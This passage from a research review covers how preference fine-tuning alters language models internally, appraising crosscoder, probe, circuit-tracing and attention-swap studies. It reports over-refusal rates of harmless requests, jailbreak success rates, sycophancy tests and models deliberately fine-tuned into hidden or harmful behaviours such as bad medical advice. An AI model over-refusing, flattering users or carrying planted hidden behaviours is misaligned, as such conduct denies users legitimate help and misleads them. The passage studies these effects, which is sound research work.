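The models' behaviour does little to explain these differences. On MT-Bench, where another model grades replies out of ten, every method except ORPO changed the average score by less than 0.3. ORPO, which used ten times DPO's learning rate, cut Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. These are also the two models in which ORPO made preference probes less accurate, so that drop may reflect general damage to the models. ORPO changed neither measure much in SmolLM.

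Sinha and colleagues also use learned features to explain the probe results. They argue that KTO builds on features the two models share, DPO rotates them, and ORPO weakens them. This part of the study is much weaker. They report training the autoencoders on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048, which is about 98 steps, so training would have ended before the learning rate reached its full value at step 100. They also report a dictionary of 4,096 features but analyze features numbered 6,910, 10,154 and 15,132, so at least one of the reported settings must be wrong.

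The crosscoders have their own problems. About 95% of their latents were dead by the end of training, meaning they no longer activated. To classify the rest, Sinha and colleagues added the lengths of each latent's vectors in the two models and computed the tuned model's share, which is 0.5 when the vectors are equally long. In 17 of 18 runs, they set the threshold for "aligned-only" at exactly 0.5, so a latent with only a slightly longer vector in the tuned model counted as exclusive to it.

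The probe results have some bearing on attention because LoRA changed only the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads. Any shift in the residual stream therefore had to begin with a head producing a different output. But the study didn't measure attention weights, so the heads may have attended to different tokens or taken different content from the same ones.

### When DPO makes behaviours easier to separate

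An earlier study, *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024), found the opposite effect for DPO. Im and Li gave Llama-2-7B statements that either fitted or contradicted a persona, such as an agreeable person, and asked whether it would say them. They used DPO to train the base model, updating all its weights, to answer "Yes" to one group and "No" to the other. After training, the final hidden states for the two groups were generally further apart, relative to the spread within each group.

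Both results can be true because the two studies measured different distinctions. Im and Li measured the hidden state from which the model chooses between "Yes" and "No". DPO pushes that state towards "Yes" for one group and towards "No" for the other, as the gradient calculation showed, so it trains the separation between the groups almost directly.

Sinha and colleagues instead tested whether a model distinguishes good responses from bad ones after reading them to the end. DPO trains a model to write the better response, which doesn't require the state at the last token to encode whether the response was good. That state doesn't help to predict any earlier part of the response, so the loss has little or no direct effect on it. Any change in how well it separates good responses from bad ones is largely a side effect, and could be an increase or a decrease.

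The studies also started from different models. Im and Li trained a base model at 20 times the newer study's learning rate, while the newer study used instruct models that already separated most pairs before DPO. The separation that Im and Li found seems to affect later training. When they reversed the labels, the DPO-trained model learned the opposite answers faster than the base model did.

### Shared features that look new

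Early crosscoder analyses often classified features as new to the fine-tuned model when the base model also had them. Minder and colleagues traced this error to the crosscoder's training loss, using the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-2B. Their comparison therefore covers every stage after pretraining rather than preference fine-tuning alone.

To keep most latents inactive, the original crosscoder adds a penalty for each one:

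fⱼ(x) · (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

This can produce two artefacts. One, "complete shrinkage", occurs when a concept is present in the base model but weaker than in the chat model. A nonzero base vector would then increase the penalty more than it reduces the error, so training shrinks that vector to zero.

In "latent decoupling", training splits a shared concept into two latents. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models, with an activation of 1 and vectors of length 1. The penalty for one shared latent is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The penalty for a chat-only latent plus a base-only latent is 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0), which is also 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared version, and if training produces the split version, a researcher finds one feature gained and another lost even though nothing has changed.

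Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to check whether latents that look exclusive to the chat model really are. For each latent, they find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations and divide this by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models contain it equally. Most of the 3,176 latents that looked chat-only in the original crosscoder failed a version of this test.

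Their fix is BatchTopK, a different rule for keeping latents inactive. It allows only a fixed number of latents to be active across a batch of text and doesn't penalise the length of the vectors. Splitting a shared concept now takes up two of those places, so training favours a single latent. With this rule, most of the latents that looked chat-only passed the check.

They also tested whether these latents affect the output by adding the latents' contributions to the base model's activations at a middle layer and running the result through the chat model's upper layers. Adding the half of the latents with the highest Δ scores removed 50% of the divergence from the chat model's own predictions, averaged over nine early tokens of the reply. Adding the other half removed only 6%. The chat model's upper layers therefore use these latents, but the experiment can't show whether the base model's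 upper layers would.

The crosscoder also misses a great deal. Using all its latents removed 78% of the divergence early in the reply and 59% over whole replies. In the whole-reply test, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it captured.

### Features on the chat template

Many of the surviving chat-specific latents are easy to interpret. Some activate on particular reasons for refusing, such as a request for dangerous instructions or a remark based on a stereotype. Others activate when the user states something false, asks about the model's feelings or specifies how long the answer should be.

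About 40% of the chat-specific latents are active mainly on the markers of the chat template. To test how much these markers matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the predictions about as close to the chat model's as adding the better half of the chat-specific latents did.

Changes in attention could have much of their effect at the template tokens. The template's last markers come after the user's message, so a refusal feature there depends on attention heads to bring information about the request. After tuning, the heads may bring more of that information, or the neurons may respond differently to the same information. A crosscoder can't distinguish these explanations. Developers also usually introduce the chat format during SFT, so many of these features may have little to do with preferences.

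### The same model before and after SimPO

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues isolated the preference stage by comparing Gemma-2-9B's instruct model with a version trained further with SimPO. The SimPO version scores 1,260 on LMArena, a ranking based on human votes, and the instruct model scores 1,241. The researchers trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents on layer 20, using 200 million tokens of web text and conversations.

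Boughorbel and colleagues found no latents exclusive to either model. Most scores lay between 0.3 and 0.6, and they considered these differences too subtle to interpret. They suggest that SimPO, when applied after instruction tuning, adjusts surface preferences without creating fundamentally new representations.

The scores are still consistent with gating. A latent that scores 0.3 has a vector 40% shorter in the SimPO model than in the original, and one that scores 0.6 has a vector 20% shorter in the original than in the SimPO model. If these differences are real, the two models have the same features but express some of them at different strengths.

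Boughorbel and colleagues then changed the comparison. They trained one crosscoder on the pretrained model and the instruct model, and another on the pretrained model and the SimPO model. The first found 113 latents specific to the instruct model, and the second found 92 specific to the SimPO model. A language model sorted the latents into categories, and the study reports how each category's share changed. The shares fit totals of 112 and 89 latents, slightly fewer than the crosscoders found, and those totals imply the counts in the last column:

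| Category | Share before SimPO | Share after SimPO | Reported change | Implied number of latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 1.79% | 4.49% | +151.7% | 2 before, 4 after |
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 before, 8 after |
| Safety and moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 before, 19 after |
| Code generation | 6.25% | 4.49% | −28.1% | 7 before, 4 after |
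| Describing itself | 8.04% | 4.49% | −44.1% | 9 before, 4 after |
| Hallucination detection | 3.57% | 1.12% | −68.5% | 4 before, 1 after |

Boughorbel and colleagues conclude that SimPO substantially strengthens safety mechanisms and may sacrifice some self-monitoring. The counts are far too small to support this. The one-third rise in safety features comes from one extra latent and a smaller total. If we treat the latents as random draws, none of the six differences is much larger than one standard error. With about 30 categories, a few large percentage changes are almost inevitable.

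The number of latents in a category also doesn't measure how often they are active or how strongly they affect the output. Because the two crosscoders learned separate dictionaries, some of the differences could come from training a crosscoder twice. Repeating the analysis with other random seeds would show how large that effect is. The direct comparison is better evidence, and it found little change.

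### Looking for smaller changes

How much that null result means depends on how small a change a crosscoder can detect. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that ordinary crosscoders overlook rare features. A crosscoder can learn only a limited number of features, and it is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, which favors common features that both models share. A feature that appears in one text in a thousand contributes little to accuracy, even if it completely changes the reply to that text.

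Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and adds a loss term for them:

L_Δ = ‖(h_after − h_before) − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ,after − dⱼ,before)‖²

where the sum covers only the reserved latents. Part of the training text consists of responses written by each of the two models, which makes their differences more frequent.

Kassem and colleagues tried the method on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to behave in one unusual way, such as giving risky financial advice or hinting at the word "gold" without saying it. They counted a model as a success if they found a latent that matched the trained behaviour and could steer it. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and the best of the older crosscoders on six. When they applied it to two identical copies of a Llama model, it found no differences. Each copy's share of a latent's total vector length stayed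 between 0.492 and 0.506.

The BatchTopK crosscoders in this comparison succeeded on about half the models or fewer, so the one Boughorbel and colleagues used may also have missed real effects of SimPO. But each of the ten models had learned something narrow that one or two latents usually explained. Ordinary preference data covers many topics and qualities, and its effects may be too diffuse for the Delta-Crosscoder as well. Training a Delta-Crosscoder on Gemma before and after SimPO would be a useful test.

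Steering also worked on most of the original models, before the narrow fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected the claim but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues pushed its activations along the latent they had found. The original model's later layers could already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning made the model activate it.

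### A direction that is present but has no effect

In other cases, a direction seems to be present in a base model, but steering along it has no effect. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, studied explanation by analogy in seven pairs of base and instruct models. For each model, Xu averaged the activations on prompts asking for an analogy, subtracted the average for prompts asking for a technical explanation, and added the resulting vector to the activations while the model answered technical prompts.

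A judge model scored the steered answers from 1 to 5 for their analogies, fluency and relevance to the question. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores for one pair from each model family. It also shows how similar the base model's vector is to the instruct model's, first for the best match between any two layers and then at the same layer in both:

| | Steered score, base | Steered score, instruct | Cosine, best match | Cosine, same layer |
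| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Xu could extract an analogy vector from every base model, but steering with it didn't work in the Gemma base models and only partly worked in the Qwen ones. Xu attributes the difference to Qwen's pretraining data, which already included instruction data. On this view, exposure to instructions gradually causes an existing direction to affect the output.

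The scores are weak evidence for that claim. Gemma's base models scored only about 1.2 for relevance with or without steering, because they don't follow instructions. That limits their harmonic mean to about 2.4, even with perfect marks for analogies and fluency. The scores also measure the quality of steered answers, not the improvement from steering. Qwen's 14B instruct model scored 2.98 on the test prompts without steering, so the vector may have contributed little to the base model's 3.05. The cosines don't clearly support a gradient either, since Qwen's advantage mostly disappears when both vectors come from the same layer.

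A better test is how much steering changes the next-token probabilities, since that doesn't require a relevant answer. In the Gemma-2-9B base model, the KL divergence didn't exceed 0.018 at any layer, compared with 0.094 at the instruct model's best layer. This suggests that the direction has much less influence before instruction tuning, though a shorter vector in the base model would also produce a smaller effect. Xu later describes the divergence in Gemma's base models as high, which contradicts these figures.

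In the baking example, pushing along the direction already changes the output before tuning, so tuning only has to make the model activate that direction more, which is gating. The Gemma result is closer to rewiring if the measured figures are right, because pushing has little effect until after tuning. Later components must have started responding to the direction, or begun responding much more strongly. They could be neurons, or attention heads that now carry the information to other tokens, but Xu's experiment can't identify them. It also can't show whether SFT or preference training made the difference, because it compares base models with released instruct models.

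## Tracing circuits: are the same attention heads used after tuning

Researchers find out which components respond to a direction like these by tracing a circuit, the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Comparing the circuits before and after tuning can help distinguish gating from rewiring.

### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge joins two nodes when the later one uses what the earlier one added to the residual stream. Almost any component can use the output of any earlier one, so even a model with 3 or 4 billion parameters has roughly 87,000 to 390,000 possible edges. The circuit for one behaviour includes only the few edges that matter most for it.

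A researcher can test a node directly by ablating it. Suppose the prompt is "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of", and the log-odds of "basketball" against "soccer" are 2. The researcher runs the model again on the same prompt but replaces one head's output with zeros, or with its average output over many prompts. If the log-odds fall to 0.5, the head contributed 1.5 to the log-odds in favour of "basketball". To ablate an edge, the researcher removes the head's output from the input of one later component and leaves it in place for the others.

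Ablating every edge separately would take far too many runs, so most studies use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects together. The researcher runs the model on the prompt above and on a second prompt with "soccer" in place of "basketball", and stores each component's output in both runs. A backward pass then gives the gradient of the log-odds at each component's input. The score for the edge from component u to component v is

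(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂xᵥ

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the two prompts, xᵥ is v's input and L is the log-odds. Three passes through the network are enough to score every edge.

EAP assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in output. If the output moves by 4 units and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is 2, but if component v stops responding after the first unit, the true effect is 0.5. This kind of shortcut can also underestimate an effect, as it did by a factor of 4.4 for one head in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026). On a task in which GPT-2 has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, the shortcut found about 70% of the five heads that full patching ranks highest. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two runs, as integrated gradients does for inputs.

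Researchers can then compare two circuits by their overlap, which is the number of components in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If two top-ten lists share eight heads, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

### A false statement against stored knowledge

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, used these methods to study what tuning does when the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. They compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on 764 to 870 prompts like the one about Messi. Both versions of each model received identical text, so differences in wording can't explain the results, though they might explain the OI-Bench attention maps.

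Before measuring anything, they fixed a rule for interpreting the results. An overlap above 0.6 counts as high and one below 0.3 as low.

| Head overlap | Edge overlap | Change in behaviour | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Small | No real change |
| High | High | Large | Strict gating |
| High | Low | Large | Gating with rewired edges |
| Low | Low | Large | Rewiring |

For behaviour, they counted how often the model's continuation contained the false answer from the prompt. They delivered each falsehood in two forms, as a single sentence and as a longer passage with invented supporting details:

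| | One sentence, base | One sentence, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

The instruct models followed the single false sentence far less often than the base models did. When the models were given the passage, the difference almost disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 12 percentage points in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to follow bare contradictions but leaves them susceptible to a well-written falsehood.

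Weaker copying is another possible reason, besides scepticism. The one-sentence prompt repeats the same words up to the missing answer, so a model can follow it by copying. Ren and Wang's word-sorting experiment suggested that instruct models gain less from earlier answers in the prompt, even when those answers are correct. The passages also repeat the false answer three to five times and end with an explicit question, so they differ from the single sentence in more than their supporting evidence. Testing the models on a single sentence that states an unfamiliar but true fact would help separate scepticism from weaker copying.

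### Mostly the same heads

Pandere and colleagues ranked the heads by how much a small change in each head's output would move the log-odds between the false and the true answer. "Context heads" push towards the answer in the prompt, and "memory heads" push towards the stored one. The researchers scored the edges with EAP-IG and compared the top 50.

| | Head overlap | Edge overlap | Fall in following after ablating five context heads, base | Same, instruct |
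| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Qwen | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Gemma | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

Two random sets of ten heads would rarely overlap by more than 0.05, so the head overlaps are far above chance. Under the rule, Llama counts as strict gating. Qwen and Gemma also count as gating, but their edge overlaps fall between the two thresholds. Qwen only just qualifies, with an average head overlap of 0.60 (0.67 for context heads and 0.54 for memory heads).

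The edge results are harder to interpret because they depend on how many edges are counted. Qwen's overlap is 0.67 for the top ten edges and 0.35 for the top thousand. Some of the difference between versions may also be noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that circuits can change a great deal when researchers resample the prompts and run the same method on the same model. Pandere and colleagues compared their overlaps with those of random sets, but not with the overlap between repeated runs on one model, which would show how high an overlap can realistically get. Noise usually lowers the overlap between two similar circuits, so it is a bigger problem for claims of rewiring than for claims of gating.

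High overlaps can be artefacts too. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found a head overlap of 0.67 between two models trained on formal proofs, but it fell to 0.03 when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Pandere and colleagues' gradient scores are unlikely to produce many ties, and their ablations provide separate evidence that the heads matter.

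In those ablations, the researchers amplified the top heads, replaced their outputs with averages or set them to zero, testing context and memory heads separately in all six models. All 36 effects went in the predicted direction. This is weaker evidence than 36 independent tests would give, because several interventions act on the same heads, and the researchers had chosen those heads for their predicted effect on the answer. The comparison with random heads is stronger evidence. Replacing the outputs of five random late-layer heads with their averages changed the rate of following the prompt by 0.03 or less on average.

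The ablation results also support gating. Ablating the five context heads removed about 46% of the base Llama's tendency to follow the false sentence and 38% of the instruct version's. The figures were 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 95% and 92% for Gemma. A small group of heads therefore accounts for a similar share of the behaviour before and after tuning, even though the behaviour is much rarer afterwards. However, the researchers seem to have picked the five heads separately in each version, so the claim that they are the same heads depends on the overlap scores. Ablating the base model's five heads in the instruct model would test that claim directly.

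### What "gating" means here

These results don't fit either side of the question in the report's title. After tuning, the model still used most of the same important heads to process the false sentence. But the sentence now decides Llama's answer about a quarter of the time, down from two thirds, so tuning changed how much the answer depends on the prompt as well as how it is worded.

Pandere and colleagues describe the cause as a slight reweighting of the same heads towards memory, but they have little direct evidence for the reweighting itself. They gave each head an index from −1 (pure memory) to 1 (pure context):

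S = (context pull − memory pull) / (|context pull| + |memory pull|)

The average index moved by −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma. Qwen's shift was towards context, although its reliance on the false sentence fell by about two thirds. The index also doesn't measure changes in strength, so S would stay the same if tuning halved both of a head's pulls.

Alternatively, the heads may do exactly what they did before, while MLP blocks support the stored answer more strongly. The false sentence would then shift the log-odds as much as before but change the answer less often, as in case 2 near the start. Yao and colleagues found that pattern in their sycophancy tests, so it is plausible here too. Pandere and colleagues counted answers but did not report how far the false sentence moved the log-odds in each version, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

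Head overlap is also a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. Gemma's two versions shared nine of their top ten heads on the single sentences, where their behaviour differed by 50 percentage points. On the passages they shared only eight, although their behaviour was almost identical. High overlap rules out a wholesale replacement of heads, but something it doesn't measure must have made the instruct models resist the single sentences.

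One possibility is that attention itself changed. A head can stay in the top ten while attending to different tokens, and the study didn't compare attention weights. Edge scores can miss this change too, because circuit discovery normally makes one decision per edge for all token positions, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out. A finding of gating therefore doesn't rule out a large change in what the same heads attend to.

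The study covers only small models and single-token answers, and about two thirds of its prompts are about athletes and their sports. The instruct models also received plain text without their usual chat template. Most importantly, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference fine-tuning from that of the other training stages. Goyal and colleagues found that reliance on supplied text fell during SFT alone, so the preference stage may have contributed little to the result.

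### Entity tracking and arithmetic

An earlier study of supervised training also found that a circuit remained after tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B statements about the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and had it complete "Box F contains the". They traced the answer to 72 attention heads that work in sequence. The early heads identify the right box's position in the list. Others pass that position to the last token, where a final group uses it to find the object and copy its name.

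They then tested these 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, only the 72 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

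The original heads alone could account for nearly all of Vicuna's performance. In the arithmetic models, they produced a little under half of the improvement, and the rest required more heads. When Prakash and colleagues traced those models' own circuits, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones, and the added heads had the same functions as the originals. Tuning therefore gated the existing heads, with some recruitment of others. The test kept every MLP block in place, so changes in those blocks may also have contributed.

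The researchers next copied the outputs of the final group of heads from the arithmetic models into the original Llama. This alone raised its accuracy to the level of the tuned models. Copying the outputs of the heads that transmit the position also helped considerably. Better information about position should let the final heads put more weight on the right object, which would be a change in attention within a mostly unchanged circuit. But because the researchers copied each head's whole output, they can't tell whether the improvement came from sharper attention or better content.

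The circuit is less stable when the model starts out bad at the task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on math problems that it mostly got wrong before tuning. Relative to their number, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Part of that difference probably comes from how changes are counted, because a node can stay in the circuit as long as one of its edges does.

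In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found more new heads after training for long mathematical reasoning. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept about two thirds of the original heads in its circuit but added many others. In a separate SFT experiment, ablating about ten of the new heads sharply lowered benchmark scores, often to near zero. GRPO added relatively few heads, and the active ones kept changing during training. But Park and colleagues built each circuit from the typical opening of that model's own answers, so some of the new heads may reflect differences in that text.

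### Online reinforcement learning and DPO

None of these studies isolates preference training. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, because they compared four models before and after their final training stage. Three of those stages used online reinforcement learning (PPO or GRPO), in which the model trains on answers it has just generated, and the fourth used DPO. All four stages focused on mathematics.

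Their nodes are whole attention blocks and whole MLP blocks. They used a form of EAP to estimate how much the loss would change if they removed each edge, then averaged the absolute scores. The table gives that average in units of 0.0001, measured over an initial stretch of each answer half as long as the average answer:

| Model and final stage | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | College Math, before | College Math, after |
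| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 5.76 | 6.52 | 5.87 | 5.99 |
| Mistral, PPO | 3.01 | 3.60 | 3.87 | 4.47 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 4.94 | 4.90 | 3.71 | 3.53 |

The scores rose after online training and fell or hardly changed after DPO. They also rose in a third online pair, which the researchers could test only on shorter extracts. The diversity of the scores generally increased with online training, but rose in some DPO tests and fell in others. DPO consistently made the scores less concentrated in a few very strong edges.

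The researchers attribute the difference to sampling. A model that keeps generating new answers trains on more varied reasoning than one that uses stored pairs, and they argue that this variety activates little-used pathways. The explanation is reasonable, but the DPO evidence comes from a single pair of models, which differs from the others in model family and training data as well as algorithm.

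The measure also depends on the model's confidence. The loss is the negative log probability of the model's own answer, and its gradient shrinks as the chosen token becomes more probable. If training raised the token's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 and changed nothing else, every edge score at that position would fall by about half. The average score can therefore change without the circuit becoming more or less active. Even when the circuit's activity does change, scores for whole attention blocks can't show which heads are involved or which tokens they attend to.

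### The heads that carry instructions

Tuning seems to change more of the heads involved in following instructions. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and specified each one with either an instruction or ten worked examples.

To find the heads that carry an instruction, the researchers recorded each head's average output at the last token of prompts that contained it. They then inserted that average into a run where uninformative text replaced the instruction, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They summed the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects to form a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream made a model do the task without any instruction. In the best models, accuracy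 rose from below 20% to above 50%.

The top heads for instructions were mostly different from those for worked examples. In base models, the heads that appeared only in the instruction list were on average several layers deeper than the heads for examples. In the instruct models, the two groups were at almost the same depth. Davidson and colleagues found no sign that training had adapted the heads for examples, and they suggest that training creates an alternative way of inferring a task from instructions.

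This is closer to rewiring than anything in the knowledge-conflict study, where the important heads moved by at most two layers. But the base models followed instructions less well, so their rankings may be less reliable.

The later layers seem to need less change. Davidson and colleagues added function vectors from instruct models to the corresponding base models. Several base models then performed the tasks almost as well as the instruct models did with the same vectors, although the Llama-3.2 models gained nothing. In the successful cases, the base model's later layers could already use the information in the vectors, so training mainly had to get earlier components to supply it.

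The study also compared training stages in OLMo-2-7B. Function vectors from instructions became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, while the final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. DPO therefore seems to strengthen the signal that an instruction produces in these heads. But this comparison measured how well the vectors work, so it does not establish that DPO moved the heads to earlier layers.

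### Refusal after SFT and ORPO

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared training methods directly. Starting from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, they trained one copy with SFT, one with SFT on written safety reasoning and one with ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training. They then used activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find the components that affect refusal.

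In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 works against refusal in all three copies. Its effect was −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. This looks like gating, because the same head has the same kind of effect at different strengths. MLP blocks played a larger part after ORPO, which could be either gating or rewiring. The other models don't show the same shift. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread the effect fairly evenly across components, and in Qwen the MLP blocks dominated under every method.

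The ORPO copy of Llama gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the prompts in one set of attacks, compared with 34.3% for the SFT copy. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous (34.4% against 59.6%). Its refusals therefore depended more on what the user was asking, even though the most prominent attention head had less effect on them. Some other component must distinguish the requests better, perhaps heads in earlier layers that bring more useful information to the late MLP blocks.

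Preference training may not be the cause. The SFT copies trained on 16,000 general prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, whereas the ORPO copies trained on 11,179 prompts with preferred and rejected responses from a safety dataset. The ORPO copies also never went through a separate SFT stage, so the study compares two ways of training a base model and can't show what preference fine-tuning does to a model that already follows instructions. The component rankings were also only moderately stable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts for Llama, the rankings correlated at 0.75 for SFT and 0.63 for ORPO.

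## What experiment would show a real change in attention

To test whether a change in attention altered the answer, a researcher has to give one model the other's attention weights and see whether its answers change. Circuit overlap and attention maps cannot establish that the change had this effect.

### Standards for explaining a change

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) propose ten standards for explaining why a model behaves differently after an update. Five apply directly here. Researchers should put the same inputs through both versions and measure them in the same way. The internal difference they report should appear where behaviour changed, but not where it stayed the same. It should persist when they reword the prompts or repeat the training with another random seed. It should not appear in a placebo model,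 which gets the same training on data that shouldn't cause the behaviour. Changing the supposed cause should also change the behaviour. The other standards cover where in the network and when in training the change appears, whether anyone can act on the explanation, and how clearly researchers document and qualify it.

Their illustration uses supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model on bad medical advice and tested it on 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms. The original model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases, and training lowered that rate significantly (95% confidence interval for the drop, 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points). A placebo model, trained with the same settings on correct advice, showed no significant change.

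Ciaperoni and colleagues then used integrated gradients to score the words of one prompt about a headache. "Headache" scored highest in the fine-tuned model, but the score for "mild" had increased most from the original model across all three random seeds. Analyzing only the fine-tuned model would not have revealed this increase, though the increase doesn't show that "mild" caused the worse advice.

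To test causation, they copied the fine-tuned model's hidden state at the third-to-last layer into the original model at each step of generation, which lowered the original's urgent-care rate by 18.3 points. Copying in the other direction raised the fine-tuned model's rate by 11.8 points, while copying an early layer had no significant effect. However, a hidden state so close to the output combines the results of nearly all the attention heads and neurons below it. Copying it would change the advice whether training had altered the heads or the neurons, so the test doesn't show whether attention changed.

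Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that without shared criteria, different methods of comparing models before and after training can give plausible but incompatible explanations, with no principled way to judge them. This is their reply to the objection that researchers already make such comparisons and that formal standards add little. Conflicting claims about whether preference tuning acts in the middle or final layers seem to support their argument. But their own medical experiment follows the standards and still can't separate the role of attention from that of the MLP blocks. Doing so requires a more specific intervention.

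### Copying attention weights between models

The experiment needs a reference model and the same model after preference tuning, such as the SFT and DPO versions from an open project. Both get the same multiple-choice question with "I think the answer is B" above it. The outcome measure is the log-odds of B against C at the position where the answer starts. Neither model generates any text before that position, so a difference in attention can't come from differences in generated text, as it might in the OI-Bench maps.

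During these two runs, the researcher stores the attention weights and value vectors of every head and the activations of every MLP block. In a third run, the reference model computes everything itself except the attention weights, which come from the tuned model:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ,tuned · f_ref(xⱼ)

In a fourth run, the researcher copies the tuned model's value vectors and MLP activations into the reference model instead. The researcher has to hold the reference model's attention weights at their original values, because the new activations would otherwise change the queries and keys that determine those weights. Two more runs make the same swaps from the reference model into the tuned one. Swaps into the reference model test whether the new attention weights are enough to produce the new behaviour, and swaps into the tuned model test whether the behaviour depends on those weights.

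The method has worked within single models. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studies looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. In one of them, a steering signal raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 251 out of 256. Copying only the steered run's attention weights into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers. Copying only the values gave none, as did copying attention weights from an unrelated input. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), copying one head's attention weights from an unpersuaded run into a persuaded run moved the model back towards its original answer, on average, for every head tested.

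A positive result would show that the behaviour depends on the new attention weights. It would not show that training changed the matrices that compute those weights, because the swap also copies changes in attention caused by changes in earlier layers.

### The recovered share

The natural measure is the share of the total change that a swap reproduces:

R = (patched − reference) / (tuned − reference)

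All three quantities are log-odds, since equal shifts in log-odds can look very different as probabilities. With invented numbers:

| Run | Log-odds of B against C | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | −1.0 | 0% |
| Reference model with the tuned attention weights | 0.2 | 40% |
| Reference model with the tuned values and MLP activations | 1.1 | 70% |
| Tuned model | 2.0 | 100% |

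The researcher should also calculate R for the push, the effect of the user's sentence on the log-odds. Otherwise, a swap could score 40% just by making B more likely in general, as in case 2 near the start.

The two shares add up to 110%, partly because the tuned model's MLP activations already contain effects of its attention. If a head in layer 10 moves more information from the user's "B", a neuron in layer 12 may fire more strongly. Copying that neuron's activation into the reference model reproduces some of the new attention's effect without the new weights, so both shares include the same change.

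The total can also fall below 100%. Suppose training doubles a head's weight on the user's letter from 0.2 to 0.4, and also doubles the support for B that each unit of weight provides, from 1 to 2. The head's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Either change alone raises it to 0.4, which is a third of the full increase, so the two shares add up to 67%. The other 33% appears only when both change.

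Putting the reference model's attention weights into the tuned model may not give the same figure as the reverse swap. If this lowered the tuned model's log-odds from 2.0 to 1.4, it would remove 20% of the change from tuning, even though the tuned model's attention weights could produce 40% of that change in the reference model. Other changes in the tuned model would then compensate for part of the loss.

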